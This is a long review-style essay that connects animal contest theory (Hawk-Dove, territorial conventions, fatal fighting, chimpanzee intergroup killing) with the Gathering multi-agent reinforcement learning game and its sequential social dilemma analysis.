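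But the game does not explain why owners should win instead of intruders. If everyone followed the opposite rule, an owner that fought back would meet an intruder ready to fight, so that rule would be stable too. Another problem, which Grafen (1987) raised in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, is that V and C depend on how the population behaves. Suppose that animals can breed only on a territory, territories last a long time, and few are vacant. If everyone respects owners, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing even if it is fatally injured. It should therefore fight, and respect for owners breaks down. Grafen called this the desperado effect, and it applies to any rule that leaves some animals permanently on the losing side. Respect for age can survive because young animals eventually become old.

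Massote and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for self-assessment in species where fights harm the contestants. If defeat greatly reduces an animal's chances of reproducing, it may have to fight however strong its opponent is. An agent in Gathering could be in the same position if a rival kept it from nearly all the apples. If it was then beaten in a shoot-out, it would lose only time in which it would have collected few apples anyway.

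Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, argue that desperation does not by itself make intruders more aggressive than owners, since an owner has just as much to lose. In their model, animals without territories can either challenge an owner or wait for one to die. Fights sometimes kill the loser, which changes the number of vacancies and the number of animals waiting for them. The model therefore calculates the value of a territory and how much an animal stands to lose by fighting for it, instead of fixing them in advance.

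Full respect for owners is stable in this model when owners often die of other causes and fights are dangerous. Everyone fights when animals without territories die quickly, owners live long, and territories are hard to find. Between these cases, owners always defend and intruders sometimes challenge them. The rule that intruders win can still be stable, but a population that starts with constant fighting is more likely to end up with full or partial respect for owners. A population with no aggression is never stable.

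Kokko and colleagues showed that respect for owners can evolve without any difference in strength, but they did not show that it usually evolved this way. They note that strong animals may end up as owners more often, and that a territory may become more valuable to an animal the longer it stays. Experiments often cannot separate an animal's willingness to fight from its ability to win.

Once neighbours have settled their borders, they may become less aggressive towards each other while still attacking strangers. Biologists call this the dear enemy effect. A neighbour already has a territory, so it may have less reason to take another, and the owner has some experience of its strength. When resident male convict cichlids faced a familiar neighbour and an unfamiliar intruder at the same time, they preferred to confront the intruder.

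How aggressively an animal treats a neighbour depends partly on how much of a threat the neighbour is. Male song sparrows are normally less aggressive towards neighbours than strangers, but they respond equally to both when their mates are fertile and a neighbour might father the chicks. Weaver ants recognise and attack neighbouring colonies more readily than distant ones, and strawberry poison frogs do not distinguish between the calls of neighbours and strangers. Repeated meetings therefore do not always lead to restraint between neighbours. A learning agent could develop such restraint only if its observations, or its memory of past encounters, let it tell rivals apart.

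### More competitors and more food

The cost-benefit models in the previous section and the Hawk-Dove game can make different predictions about the same change in the environment. *Resource defense in a group-foraging context* (Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant, 2003) compares their predictions for the frequency of aggression per animal. Resource defence theory predicts that aggression peaks at intermediate levels of both food abundance and competitor density. Earlier game models predicted that aggression would rise steadily with competitor density and fall steadily as food became more abundant.

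Dubois and colleagues built a game in which one animal finds a clump of food and others try to join it. The players differ in competitive ability, and the finder and the joiner can get different amounts of food. When the animals compete in pairs, aggression rises with competitor density, as in the earlier games. When several competitors can challenge for the same clump, both the gains and the losses from defending it increase with their number, and aggression rises and then falls as density increases.

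The disagreement about competitor density therefore comes from an assumption about how animals meet. A pairwise game leaves out the possibility that other rivals move in while an owner drives one off. The number of learning agents that can reach the same food at once predicts their behavior better than the total number on the map.

The models make different predictions about how food affects aggression. Dubois and colleagues predicted that aggression would always fall as clumps of food became more common, rather than peak at an intermediate level. The trout were most aggressive at an intermediate ration, but this result does not directly refute the prediction, because the researchers varied the amount of food at a single feeder, not the number of clumps. An animal that can easily find another clump can eat there instead of fighting, but a larger ration at the same feeder does not give it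 that option.

Dubois and Giraldeau (2005), in *Fighting for resources*, also questioned the assumption that an animal deciding whether to take food from an owner faces the same choice as an owner deciding whether to defend it. Food can be worth defending even when it is not worth attacking for. Suppose an owner has six units of food left. Each side loses the equivalent of two units by fighting and has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth one unit on average. A newcomer that could peacefully collect two units at the edge of the patch should not attack an owner that will resist. But if a newcomer attacks anyway, the owner must either fight for an average gain of one unit or leave with nothing, so it should fight.

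Dubois and Giraldeau separated the two decisions and predicted that as group size increased, the frequency of aggression would rise and then fall, while individuals would become slightly less aggressive. Richer clumps would make aggression more frequent, though with diminishing effect, but individuals would become less aggressive when the clumps were very rich. The number of attacks could therefore rise while each animal became less willing to attack. They concluded that most existing experiments agreed with their model, but that its predictions about frequency and aggressiveness still needed explicit tests.

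The 2005 model also predicted more aggression as clumps became more common, the opposite of the 2003 result. *Why do foragers fight for food?*, an unpublished manuscript by Vahl, van Doorn and Weissing, attributes many such contradictions to small differences in assumptions. In the 2003 model, for example, other animals always discover a forager that has found food, but the forager never comes across food that another animal holds, so it has no chance to steal.

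Vahl and colleagues built a model that includes both possibilities. A food item provides 10 units of energy, and a fight uses one unit of energy and takes two seconds. When unclaimed food is hard to find, animals evolve to fight both as owners and as searchers, because they would find little else in the time saved by avoiding a fight. When food is plentiful and competitors do not meet too often, only one side in each conflict fights. That side can be the owner or the searcher, depending on how the population started.

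On the lower side of the dome, aggression declines when food is very scarce. It does not decline in this model, because the animals are fighting over an item they have already found, which provides 10 units of energy however rare such items are. A territory with very little food is worth less, and attacking in Gathering is more like fighting for a territory in this respect.

### Fighting over food that runs out

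Gathering also differs from most Hawk-Dove models in that rivals reduce each other's food just by eating nearby. *Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources* (Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur, 2012) simulated this kind of competition to see whether attack would evolve in a population that started entirely peaceful.

The simulated world was a square 200 units across, with opposite edges joined, and contained 50,000 food items worth one unit of energy each. In the most crowded version, the researchers used a quarter of the area to save computing time. When an animal ate an item, another appeared elsewhere, so food could run out locally but not in the world as a whole. The food was spread evenly, loosely clumped, or confined to 40 round patches, each with a radius of 5 units. Loose clumping gave nearly the same results as an even spread.

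Animals could see food within 1 unit and competitors within 5. An animal that had found food faced a possible conflict with each competitor in range. If only one of the two was aggressive, it won and the other fled. If both were aggressive, they fought, one won at random, and both lost 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 units of energy. At the end of each generation, animals reproduced in proportion to the energy they had collected, and their offspring inherited their behaviour with occasional small mutations.

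In the basic version, both animals decided at the same moment and the loser fled until it was 5 units away. Attack evolved only when food was in patches. The winner could drive the loser off its patch, so each animal had a strong reason to try to win. With evenly spread food, the time and energy lost in conflicts outweighed the gain from having fewer competitors nearby. Aggression was also lower when animals lost more from fighting and when the population was denser.

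The researchers then randomly assigned different roles to the two animals in each conflict, and both could see the roles. The roles did not affect strength, but when food was patchy, attacking now evolved at every fighting cost. When fights were costly, these arbitrary roles served the same purpose as ownership in the ownership convention. Animals in one role attacked and those in the other fled, so attacks were common but fights were rare.

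Other changes to the encounter had larger effects. The table shows the results for animals with different roles:

| Encounter rule | Food in patches | Food spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Both decide at once; losers must flee 5 units | Attack evolves | Animals stay peaceful |
| Both decide at once; losers choose how far to flee | Attack disappears or becomes much rarer | Attack evolves at low and medium population density |
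| Both decide at once, based on distance; losers must flee 5 units | Animals attack all but the most distant rivals in view | Much the same, at slightly shorter distances |
| One decides whether to attack, then the other whether to fight back | Attack is rare unless fights are very costly or the population is sparse | Attack is also rare when fights cost little |

Letting losers choose how far to flee reversed the effect of patchiness on whether attack was worthwhile. On patchy food, losers evolved to stop while still within the winner's view. The outcome of a fight then made little difference to either side, so attack was no longer worthwhile. On evenly spread food, a loser could feed just as well elsewhere, so it ran a long way to avoid further trouble. That gave the winner a larger area to itself and made attack worthwhile.

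When animals could consider distance, they avoided wasting effort on rivals too far away to affect their food. An animal willing to attack from slightly further away than the others also won some extra encounters without a fight, because its opponents were still peaceful at that distance. Attack distance therefore kept increasing until it covered most of the animals' field of view.

The basic Hawk-Dove game predicts fewer Hawks as the cost of fighting, C, increases. When one animal decided first, a higher cost led to more attacks. Animals usually avoided starting conflicts when the cost was low, but when it was very high, an animal under attack usually fled, so attacking nearby rivals carried little risk.

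These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in nature. Hinsch and colleagues chose many of the numbers to keep the simulation manageable and did not model a particular species. They consider it plausible that real animals start conflicts unilaterally and take distance into account, but whether losers control how far they flee probably varies between species.

Still, the results show that food supply and the drawbacks of fighting only partly predict how agents will behave. Two learning environments with identical food could produce opposite behaviour if agents can avoid encounters or return immediately after losing in one but not the other. In Gathering, the designers set how long the loser is removed, so the winner is guaranteed a period without competition, which few animals can get by chasing a rival.

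## When is it worth removing a rival instead of chasing it away?

An animal that chases a rival off its food may have to chase it again an hour later. Killing the rival would save those later chases, yet most animal contests end with one side retreating. Removal usually takes longer than a chase and is more dangerous. It is better than chasing only if

g(T_R − T_C) > k

Here g is what the attacker gains per hour while the rival is away, T_R and T_C are how long the rival stays away after removal and after a chase, and k is the extra loss from removing the rival instead of chasing it. Suppose g is 2 units of food per hour and removal lasts 50 hours. If a chase keeps the rival away for 3 hours, removal is better as long as the extra loss is below 94 units. If a chase keeps it away for 45 hours, the extra loss must be below 10 units.

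### Fights to the death

For most animals, the largest part of k is the risk of dying in the attempt. In 1990, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled when animals should accept that risk. Fatal fighting should evolve when the current prize is large compared with the reproduction an animal can expect afterwards, as Leimar and McNamara explain in *Game theory in biology* (2023).

A simplified version of the argument needs three quantities: the value of the prize (V), the offspring an animal can expect from the rest of its life (F), and its chance of winning (q). If it retreats, it keeps F. If it fights until one side dies, it gets V + F with probability q and nothing otherwise. Fighting is better when

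q(V + F) > F, or V/F > (1 − q)/q

This is the reverse of the condition for retreat in the Hawk-Dove game, assuming that the loser dies and has no more offspring. Suppose the prize is worth one offspring. An animal that can expect ten more offspring if it survives should fight to the death only if its chance of winning is above 91%. If it can expect only 0.1 more, a chance above 9% is enough.

The known cases fit this pattern. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, although they are probably relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. Males of the parasitoid wasp *Anastatus disparis* live for only five to eight days in the field, so a single mating may be a large share of a male's lifetime total, according to *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis*. By contrast, Massote and colleagues point out that male damselflies that lose a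 contest over a mating site have alternatives. The most informative comparison is between species of fig wasp, whose males fight over the females in a fig. Leimar and McNamara report that injuries are more severe in species where fewer females emerge.

Removing a rival is also more worthwhile when it cannot leave. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* lists conditions that favour fatal fights, including compact, valuable resources that competitors cannot leave. The nematodes it describes, a kind of roundworm, develop and reproduce inside a dead insect. A male that loses a fight there remains a competitor, so chasing it away achieves little.

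An animal near death has more reason to kill a rival over something it can use at once, because it has little to lose by fighting. But if killing the rival would only free food for later, the animal has less reason to do it, since it has little time left to eat that food. Near the end of an episode in Gathering, an agent risks few apples by fighting, but it also has few steps left to collect the apples that a successful attack would free.

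### Killing at low risk

Removing a rival can be worthwhile for a smaller prize if the attacker is in almost no danger. Wrangham (1999), in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, proposed this explanation for lethal raids by chimpanzees. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts that animals will kill neighbours when their groups are hostile and one party is strong enough to attack the other at almost no risk to itself. Chimpanzee communities defend territories but split into smaller parties to forage, so several males sometimes find a neighbour alone.

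*Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* (Wrangham and Glowacki, 2012) reports that when two chimpanzee parties each include several adult males, they scream and charge, sometimes for 45 minutes or more, but seldom touch each other before one or both withdraw. In lethal attacks, several males typically attack a lone male or a mother with her young. Some hold the victim down while others beat and bite it, and observers had seen no wounds on the killers worse than scratches. The group could also safely chase a lone male away, but he could return with companions, whereas killing him weakens his community in every later contest.

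Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and four communities of bonobos, a closely related ape, observed for a combined 92 years. The records included 152 killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. Observers saw 58 of the chimpanzee killings, inferred 41 from evidence such as a body with bite wounds, and suspected the other 53. Of the 99 observed or inferred killings by chimpanzees, 62 were between communities. In the 30 of these with full counts of both sides, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one.

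That ratio includes only attacks that ended in a death, so it does not show how often parties with the same advantage left a neighbour alone. The attackers' safety also does not explain every choice of victim. Attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and spared her, although they appeared able to kill her too.

One chimpanzee community seems to have gained a lot by killing its neighbours. Wood, Watts and colleagues studied the Ngogo chimpanzees of Uganda in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025). The Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008 and then expanded their territory by 22%. Births rose from 15 in the three years before the expansion to 37 in the three years after, and an infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The share of trees in fruit did not rise between the two periods,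 so a general improvement in food is a less likely explanation. Still, this is a before-and-after comparison of a single community, and the killings may have helped infants partly by reducing the threat from neighbouring males.

The Ngogo community later split in two. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the new groups then attacked the other 24 times in seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers came from the smaller group, which had 10 males against 30 when the split was complete, according to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026). But several of them attacked together each time, so the number of fighters present at an encounter can matter more than the size of the whole group. Sciency Thoughts also notes that closer bonds may have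 given the smaller group an advantage.

### Does human disturbance explain the killings?

Some researchers attribute chimpanzee killings to human activities such as feeding the animals or destroying their habitat. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing 16 statistical models of the number of killings by each chimpanzee community. The best model used only the number of adult males and the population density, and killings increased with both. It had 6.8 times as much support as a model based on artificial feeding, the size of the protected area and a score for human disturbance. Ngogo, where disturbance was relatively low and researchers never fed the chimpanzees, had the highest rate of killing, while there were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most.

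Only density had a clear effect when the analysis left out Ngogo, and only the number of males did when the suspected killings were added. No measure of human impact had a clear effect in either version. Wilson and colleagues regarded high density as a sign of abundant natural food, but it may also make neighbours meet more often, so the density result does not show that more food makes killing more worthwhile.

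In *Born to Live*, Ferguson accepts that chimpanzees fight to protect food but rejects the idea that they will take any safe opportunity to kill a rival. He argues that deadly conflict arises from heightened competition for food and other disturbances, all linked to human impact. His 2023 book, *Chimpanzees, War, and History*, makes this case by examining the history behind every reported killing. In *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, Wilson, Wrangham and most of their co-authors argue that human impacts are neither necessary nor sufficient for deadly conflict.

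Neither method is decisive. A single disturbance score for a site could miss a local event that led to a particular killing, but anyone who searches a site's history for human disturbance will probably find some, whether or not it caused the violence. Ngogo is the hardest case for Ferguson because it combines little disturbance with many killings. A respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees there in 2017, which would count as a human impact if people had introduced the disease. But most of the killings that preceded the territorial expansion happened long before the epidemic.

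Critics also object that killings between communities are rare. The 62 cases amount to about one per community every seven years. This low rate is compatible with a strong tendency to kill when an opportunity arises, because opportunities are also rare. At one site, Kanyawara, chimpanzees encountered neighbours on only 1.9% of the days that observers followed them. The low rate of killing does make the tendency harder to measure.

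### Who gains when a rival disappears?

An attacker often has to share the benefit of removing a rival with others. Suppose that n agents equally share an income L, such as all the apples that appear in a given period. Each gets L/n. If one agent disappears, each survivor gets L/(n − 1), so the gain per survivor is

L/(n − 1) − L/n = L/(n(n − 1))

| Agents before the removal | Income of each | Gain of each survivor | Attacker's part of the freed income |
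|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L/2 | L/2 | All |
| 3 | L/3 | L/6 | One half |
| 5 | L/5 | L/20 | One quarter |
| 12 | L/12 | L/132 | One eleventh |

Only the attacker bears the losses from an attack, but the other survivors gain as much as it does, so each agent would be better off if another one attacked. If 132 apples appear while the rival is away, the attacker gains 66 extra apples if there were two agents before the attack, 22 if there were three, and one if there were twelve. If attacking sets an agent back the equivalent of 10 apples, it is worthwhile with up to four agents but not with five.

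If the only cost is lost feeding time, there is a simpler condition. Let L now be the income per step. An attack that takes s steps loses the attacker sL/n, and a removal that lasts T steps brings it TL/(n(n − 1)). The attack is therefore worthwhile when

T > s(n − 1)

An attack that takes 10 steps is worthwhile only if the rival then stays away for more than 10 steps when there are two agents, or more than 110 when there are twelve. The amount of food doesn't affect these thresholds, as long as the remaining agents can collect everything that appears.

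Removing several rivals can be worthwhile even when removing one is not. With twelve agents, the first removal adds only L/132 to the attacker's income, but the eleventh adds L/2. Together the eleven removals add 11L/12, or an average of L/12 each. To benefit this much, the attacker must remove rivals faster than they return, and must keep attacking even though its early attacks may lose it more than they gain.

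The calculation also assumes that all agents compete equally for the same food, which is often untrue. If twelve agents are spread over six patches, two at each, an attacker that removes its neighbour gains half the income of its patch, so the relevant n is two, at least until agents from other patches move in.

Coalitions can reduce the risk to each attacker or keep the benefit from outsiders. If three of twelve agents remove a rival and keep its income for themselves, each gains L/36, compared with L/132 if all eleven remaining agents share it. Chimpanzee attackers do not seem to exclude other males of their community. Wood and colleagues note that males of the Ngogo group fathered all its offspring, so the group's males shared in the rise in births and infant survival. Wrangham and Glowacki found no evidence that participants in raids receive social rewards or that others punish males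 who stay away. A male could apparently benefit without joining, but when several attackers face one victim, the danger is so low that even a small share of the gain may be enough reason to join.

The gain from removing a rival also depends on how unequally the food is divided. If one of twelve agents takes half of all the food and the other eleven share the rest equally, removing the dominant agent raises each survivor's income by L/22, six times the gain under equal shares. But an agent that can take half the food may be dangerous to attack, and another agent may take its place.

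### When a newcomer takes the empty place

Removing a rival is worth little if another soon replaces it. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, a researcher netted the male that held a patch and released him after another male had arrived. Field observers also saw newcomers occupy patches whose owners had left temporarily. Killing a patch's occupant would therefore not keep the patch empty for long.

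The effect is easy to calculate if newcomers have a constant chance of arriving at each moment. Suppose the average wait for one is r steps and the rival is away for T steps. The place then stays empty for an average of

r(1 − e^(−T/r)) steps

where e is about 2.718. If r is 25, a removal time of 25 steps leaves the place empty for about 16 steps. Quadrupling the removal time to 100 raises this only to about 25, and even permanent removal cannot raise it further. A temporary removal can also backfire, because the attacker may face both the newcomer and the old rival once the old one returns. The newcomer may be more troublesome too, if the old rival was a settled neighbour that had stopped challenging the border.

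Male chimpanzees are unusually hard to replace because they stay in the community where they were born, so no male from outside takes a dead male's place. The community has to raise another, and Wilson and colleagues counted males as old enough to take part in fights between groups only from the age of 12. No new agents arrive in Gathering either. If the designers added one as soon as another disappeared, the attacker would gain almost nothing even from a permanent removal.

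## What did learning agents do in the Gathering game?

Gathering is close to the best case for removing a rival under the conditions in the previous section, because it has two agents, no newcomers and no risk of injury. Leibo and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built the game to test whether learning agents would come into conflict when apples were scarce. They did, and many later environments have kept the game's central rule, which lets agents fire a beam that earns no reward and temporarily removes the agent it hits.

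### The agents and their training

Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side, but nothing behind it. It receives this view as a colour image of 16 by 21 pixels. Each agent appears blue in its own image and its rival appears red, so both face the same problem. The network that chooses an agent's actions receives only the current image and has no memory, so a rival that has left the agent's view no longer affects what it does.

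The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each of the eight actions. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. That makes about 34,000 adjustable numbers if every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. Training lasted 40 million steps, split into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

The agents acted entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. At that rate, an agent still fired at random on about one step in 80. The agents learned from a store of recent experience, normally the last 100,000 steps. New experience replaced old, so an agent could adjust to changes in its rival's behaviour, but some of the experience it learned from was up to a hundred episodes old.

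Leibo and colleagues varied the number of frames before a collected apple reappears, which they called "abundance", and the removal time, which they called "conflict-cost".

### Scarce apples and long removals

The agents learned to fire more often when apples reappeared slowly or disabled rivals stayed out of the game longer. These differences emerged early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often the agents fired, it almost always made them fire more. The attacks were therefore probably not just left over from random behavior early in training, since more practice would then have reduced them.

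At very high abundance, apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, and even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack. A learner that never has enough can be expected to have this upper threshold, above which it does not learn to attack.

Leibo and colleagues did not report the decline in aggression that ecological models predict when resources are very scarce. Unlike a sunbird, a Gathering agent cannot starve, so apples stay useful to it however scarce they are.

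Leibo and colleagues are less clear about how the two features combine. Their text describes policies as highly aggressive when apples were scarce *or* removals were long, but a caption attributes aggression to environments that *combine* scarcity with costly conflict. Shortening removal times might prevent attacks over scarce apples if attack requires both features, but it would not if scarcity alone is enough.

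DeepMind also published an account for general readers. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes the effect of scarcity but not the effect of removal time, and suggests that trained agents approximate the perfectly rational individual of economic theory. The research paper is more cautious. It treats Q-learning as a candidate theory of how animals form habits, so the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises from habit, not deliberation. The cautious reading seems better, because these agents have no memory and cannot foresee what a rival will learn.

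### Was the firing aimed at anyone?

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were in the game. Without this adjustment, a successful attacker could look peaceful, because it has nobody to shoot at while its rival is out of the game.

The count includes every shot, even those fired when the rival was not in the line of fire. Some of the extra firing under scarcity could be aimless, because scarcity also gives agents more idle time. When an agent is idle, its estimated values for firing and standing still may be nearly equal, so small errors in the network could determine which it does. Counting only hits, or only shots fired with the rival in range, would help to separate aimless firing from attack.

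Longer removals might also inflate the measure of aggressiveness, even if the agents' behaviour did not change. Leibo and colleagues say that they divided the number of shots by the time both agents were present, but they don't say whether they left out shots fired while one was absent. Suppose an agent fires on one step in 20, whether or not its rival is there, and the rival is absent for half of a 1,000-step episode. If all 50 shots are counted but divided by only 500 steps, the rate is 0.1, twice the agent's real rate.

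The number of apples these agents collected against each other is better evidence that they were attacking, because aimless firing would not bring in more apples.

### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

In a social dilemma, individuals have an incentive to act in ways that leave everyone worse off. The standard models are two-player games in which each player chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. In Gathering, an agent takes hundreds of small actions, none of which is cooperative or hostile by itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore classified whole policies as cooperating or defecting, and called this kind of game a sequential social dilemma.

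Their definition starts with a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy fires, and two cut-offs. Policies below the lower one count as cooperative and policies above the higher one as defecting, while those in between count as neither. Write V(π, π′) for the return an agent can expect if it follows policy π and its rival follows π′. With a peaceful policy C and an aggressive policy D, there are four possible payoffs:

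- R = V(C, C), the reward when both are peaceful
- T = V(D, C), the temptation to attack a peaceful rival
- S = V(C, D), the "sucker" payoff to a peaceful agent facing an attacker
- P = V(D, D), the punishment when both are aggressive

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P, so both do better under peace than under mutual attack.
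2. R > S, so peace is better than being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so two peaceful agents collect more in total than an attacker and its victim.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

Nobody can calculate these payoffs directly from the rules of Gathering, because they depend on how well each policy moves and aims. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by simulation:

1. They trained agents under many combinations of apple delay and removal time.
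2. They took policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals as the peaceful set, and policies from environments with scarce apples and long removals as the aggressive set.
3. For each of the two players, they drew one peaceful and one aggressive policy at random, and matched these against each other for an episode.
4. They entered the apples collected in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeated the draw until the averages settled.
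5. They did this for every combination of apple delay and removal time that they tested.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. This approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, is older than deep reinforcement learning. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to work around 2000 on situations such as auctions and supply chains, which researchers could simulate but not write down as a game. They warn that an empirical game usually covers only some of the possible strategies, and that its payoffs contain sampling error.

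The first warning matters more for Gathering. The matrix compares peaceful policies with aggressive ones, but leaves out a policy that collects apples until its rival fires and then fires back. Such a policy might do well against both. The matrix also treats each player as choosing a policy once, before play begins. In the game, one player can see what the other has started to do and respond, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes about such games in general.

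How Leibo and colleagues sorted the policies may also have affected the payoffs. The peaceful policies came from environments where rivals seldom fired, so they had little chance to learn to dodge. Against an attacker, they would probably collect fewer apples than equally peaceful policies that had learned to dodge. The matrix may therefore exaggerate how badly peaceful agents do against aggressive ones.

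### Greed, fear and the prisoner's dilemma

The fourth condition contains two different motives for attack. Greed means that T is greater than R, so an agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival. Fear means that P is greater than S, so an agent facing an attacker does better by attacking too. Three classic games differ in which motives they contain. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use to illustrate them:

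| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking is the better choice whatever the rival does, but if both players attack, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if neither did. Not every version of Gathering was a social dilemma, but most of the social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas.

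Greed is present because an attacker can have all the apples while its rival is away. Fear is also present, because an agent facing an attacker got time alone with the apples only if it attacked too. Leibo and colleagues found that two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time to collect alone.

A simplified calculation shows how this depends on removal time. Suppose that one apple appears at every step and that a lone agent can collect them all. Removing a rival takes 10 steps, during which an attacker collects nothing and a peaceful rival collects everything. Two attackers also fight for 10 steps, during which neither collects anything, and each wins half the time. The average number of apples per 100 steps is then:

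| Removal time | R | T | S | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 50 | 33 | 67 | 17 | Neither greed nor fear |
| 15 steps | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 | Greed only (Chicken) |
| 50 steps | 50 | 83 | 17 | 42 | Greed and fear (Prisoner's Dilemma) |

Greed appears once the removal lasts longer than the attack, which is the condition from the previous section for two agents. Fear appears once the removal lasts more than twice as long as the attack. In between, an agent should attack a peaceful rival but not an aggressive one. (The third condition holds only as a tie here, because T and S always add up to 100. It would hold strictly if a lone agent missed even a few apples.)

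If apples appeared so fast that each agent could collect as many with a rival present as without one, T would fall below R, because the attacker would lose 10 steps of collecting and gain nothing from removing the rival.

In the Hawk-Dove game, fear is present only when the prize is worth more than the harm from an injury. When the harm is greater than the prize, the game is a form of Chicken. Gathering agents cannot be injured, which may be why their dilemmas were mostly prisoner's dilemmas.

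A payoff matrix shows how policies perform against each other, but not which ones agents will learn. An agent must learn to aim before it can choose to attack, and until it does, attacking may seem useless even if it would increase its reward in the long run. Leibo and colleagues made this point with a second game, Wolfpack, and by varying the agents' networks and how heavily they discounted future rewards.

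### How far do the results extend?

The two agents in the experiment had the same kind of network, the same actions and the same rewards. Training could still make one a better shot than the other, but the researchers did not deliberately vary such differences, so the experiment cannot show whether a strong agent attacks a weak rival more readily than an equal one. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) later extended the definitions to unequal players. It gives each player its own four payoffs, and its condition for greed requires both players to be tempted to defect. A game in which only the stronger agent gains from attacking a peaceful rival would not meet this condition, although that agent would still have a reason to attack.

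The agents also played on a single map, where the apples grew in one place. Zenaida doves fought most over food that was clumped and predictable, as these apples were. With the same apple delay, agents might attack less if the apples were scattered, because driving a rival out of one area would free only a few of them.

No published study appears to have repeated the full set of apple delays and removal times. The closest follow-up is *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018), which fixed the apple delay at 40 frames and the removal time at 20, and shortened training episodes to at most 100 steps. It also used another learning method, actor-critic, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. Users of an open version of the environment, *deepmind MAS enviroment*, are asked to cite this paper.

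Wang and colleagues produced peaceful and aggressive policies by changing the rewards instead of the environment. An agent's training reward was its own apples plus a fraction of its rival's:

r′ = r(own) + a × r(rival)

Agents trained with a = 0 learned the policies that served as the aggressive extreme, and agents trained with a = 0.5 learned the peaceful extreme. The researchers then blended the two in different proportions and matched the blends against each other. An agent generally collected more by becoming more aggressive while its rival stayed the same, but both collected less when both became more aggressive. This is the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma, so that part of the 2017 result holds for a different learning method and a different way of sorting policies. Because it used only one apple delay and one removal time, the study can't show whether scarcity causes attacks.

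Wang and colleagues also showed that a prisoner's dilemma need not end in mutual attack. They built an agent that estimates how cooperative its rival is from a sequence of observations, then acts slightly more cooperatively than its rival. When two such agents started with aggressive policies, they ended up fully cooperating. This took longer in Gathering than in the researchers' other game because each agent judged the other mainly by how often it fired, so when one kept firing, the other attacked. An agent that can reciprocate may therefore behave differently from the 2017 agents in an environment with the same payoffs.

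The Survivor game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* is a looser parallel to the effect of scarcity. Agents killed each other in the version with 630 agents but not in the version with about 225. Both versions rewarded group attacks, so that reward alone cannot explain the difference, but its presence still makes the game weak evidence for the effect of scarcity.

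### A rule that changed the outcome

Some later research uses the name Gathering for a different game. In the game used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021), apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps. The beam is 5 squares wide and reaches 20 squares ahead, so it needs less careful aim than one that travels in a straight line.

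The existing code for this game let two agents disable each other in the same step. Smith and colleagues found that agents trained with this code could repeatedly disable each other, so neither collected anything. They treated the rule as an error and removed it.

The rule affects more than this one program. Fear depends on two attackers taking turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. If they always remove each other at the same moment, P falls to about zero. A peaceful agent that collects even a few apples between attacks then does better than one that fires back, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game of Chicken. This can happen without any change in the supply of apples or the removal time, so a prediction based only on those two numbers would miss it.

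### What later environments kept

Later papers have used the definition of a sequential social dilemma more than the original game. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) applies the same cut-offs and payoff matrix to another game, and *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, uses the 2017 definition and a 2018 extension to more players.

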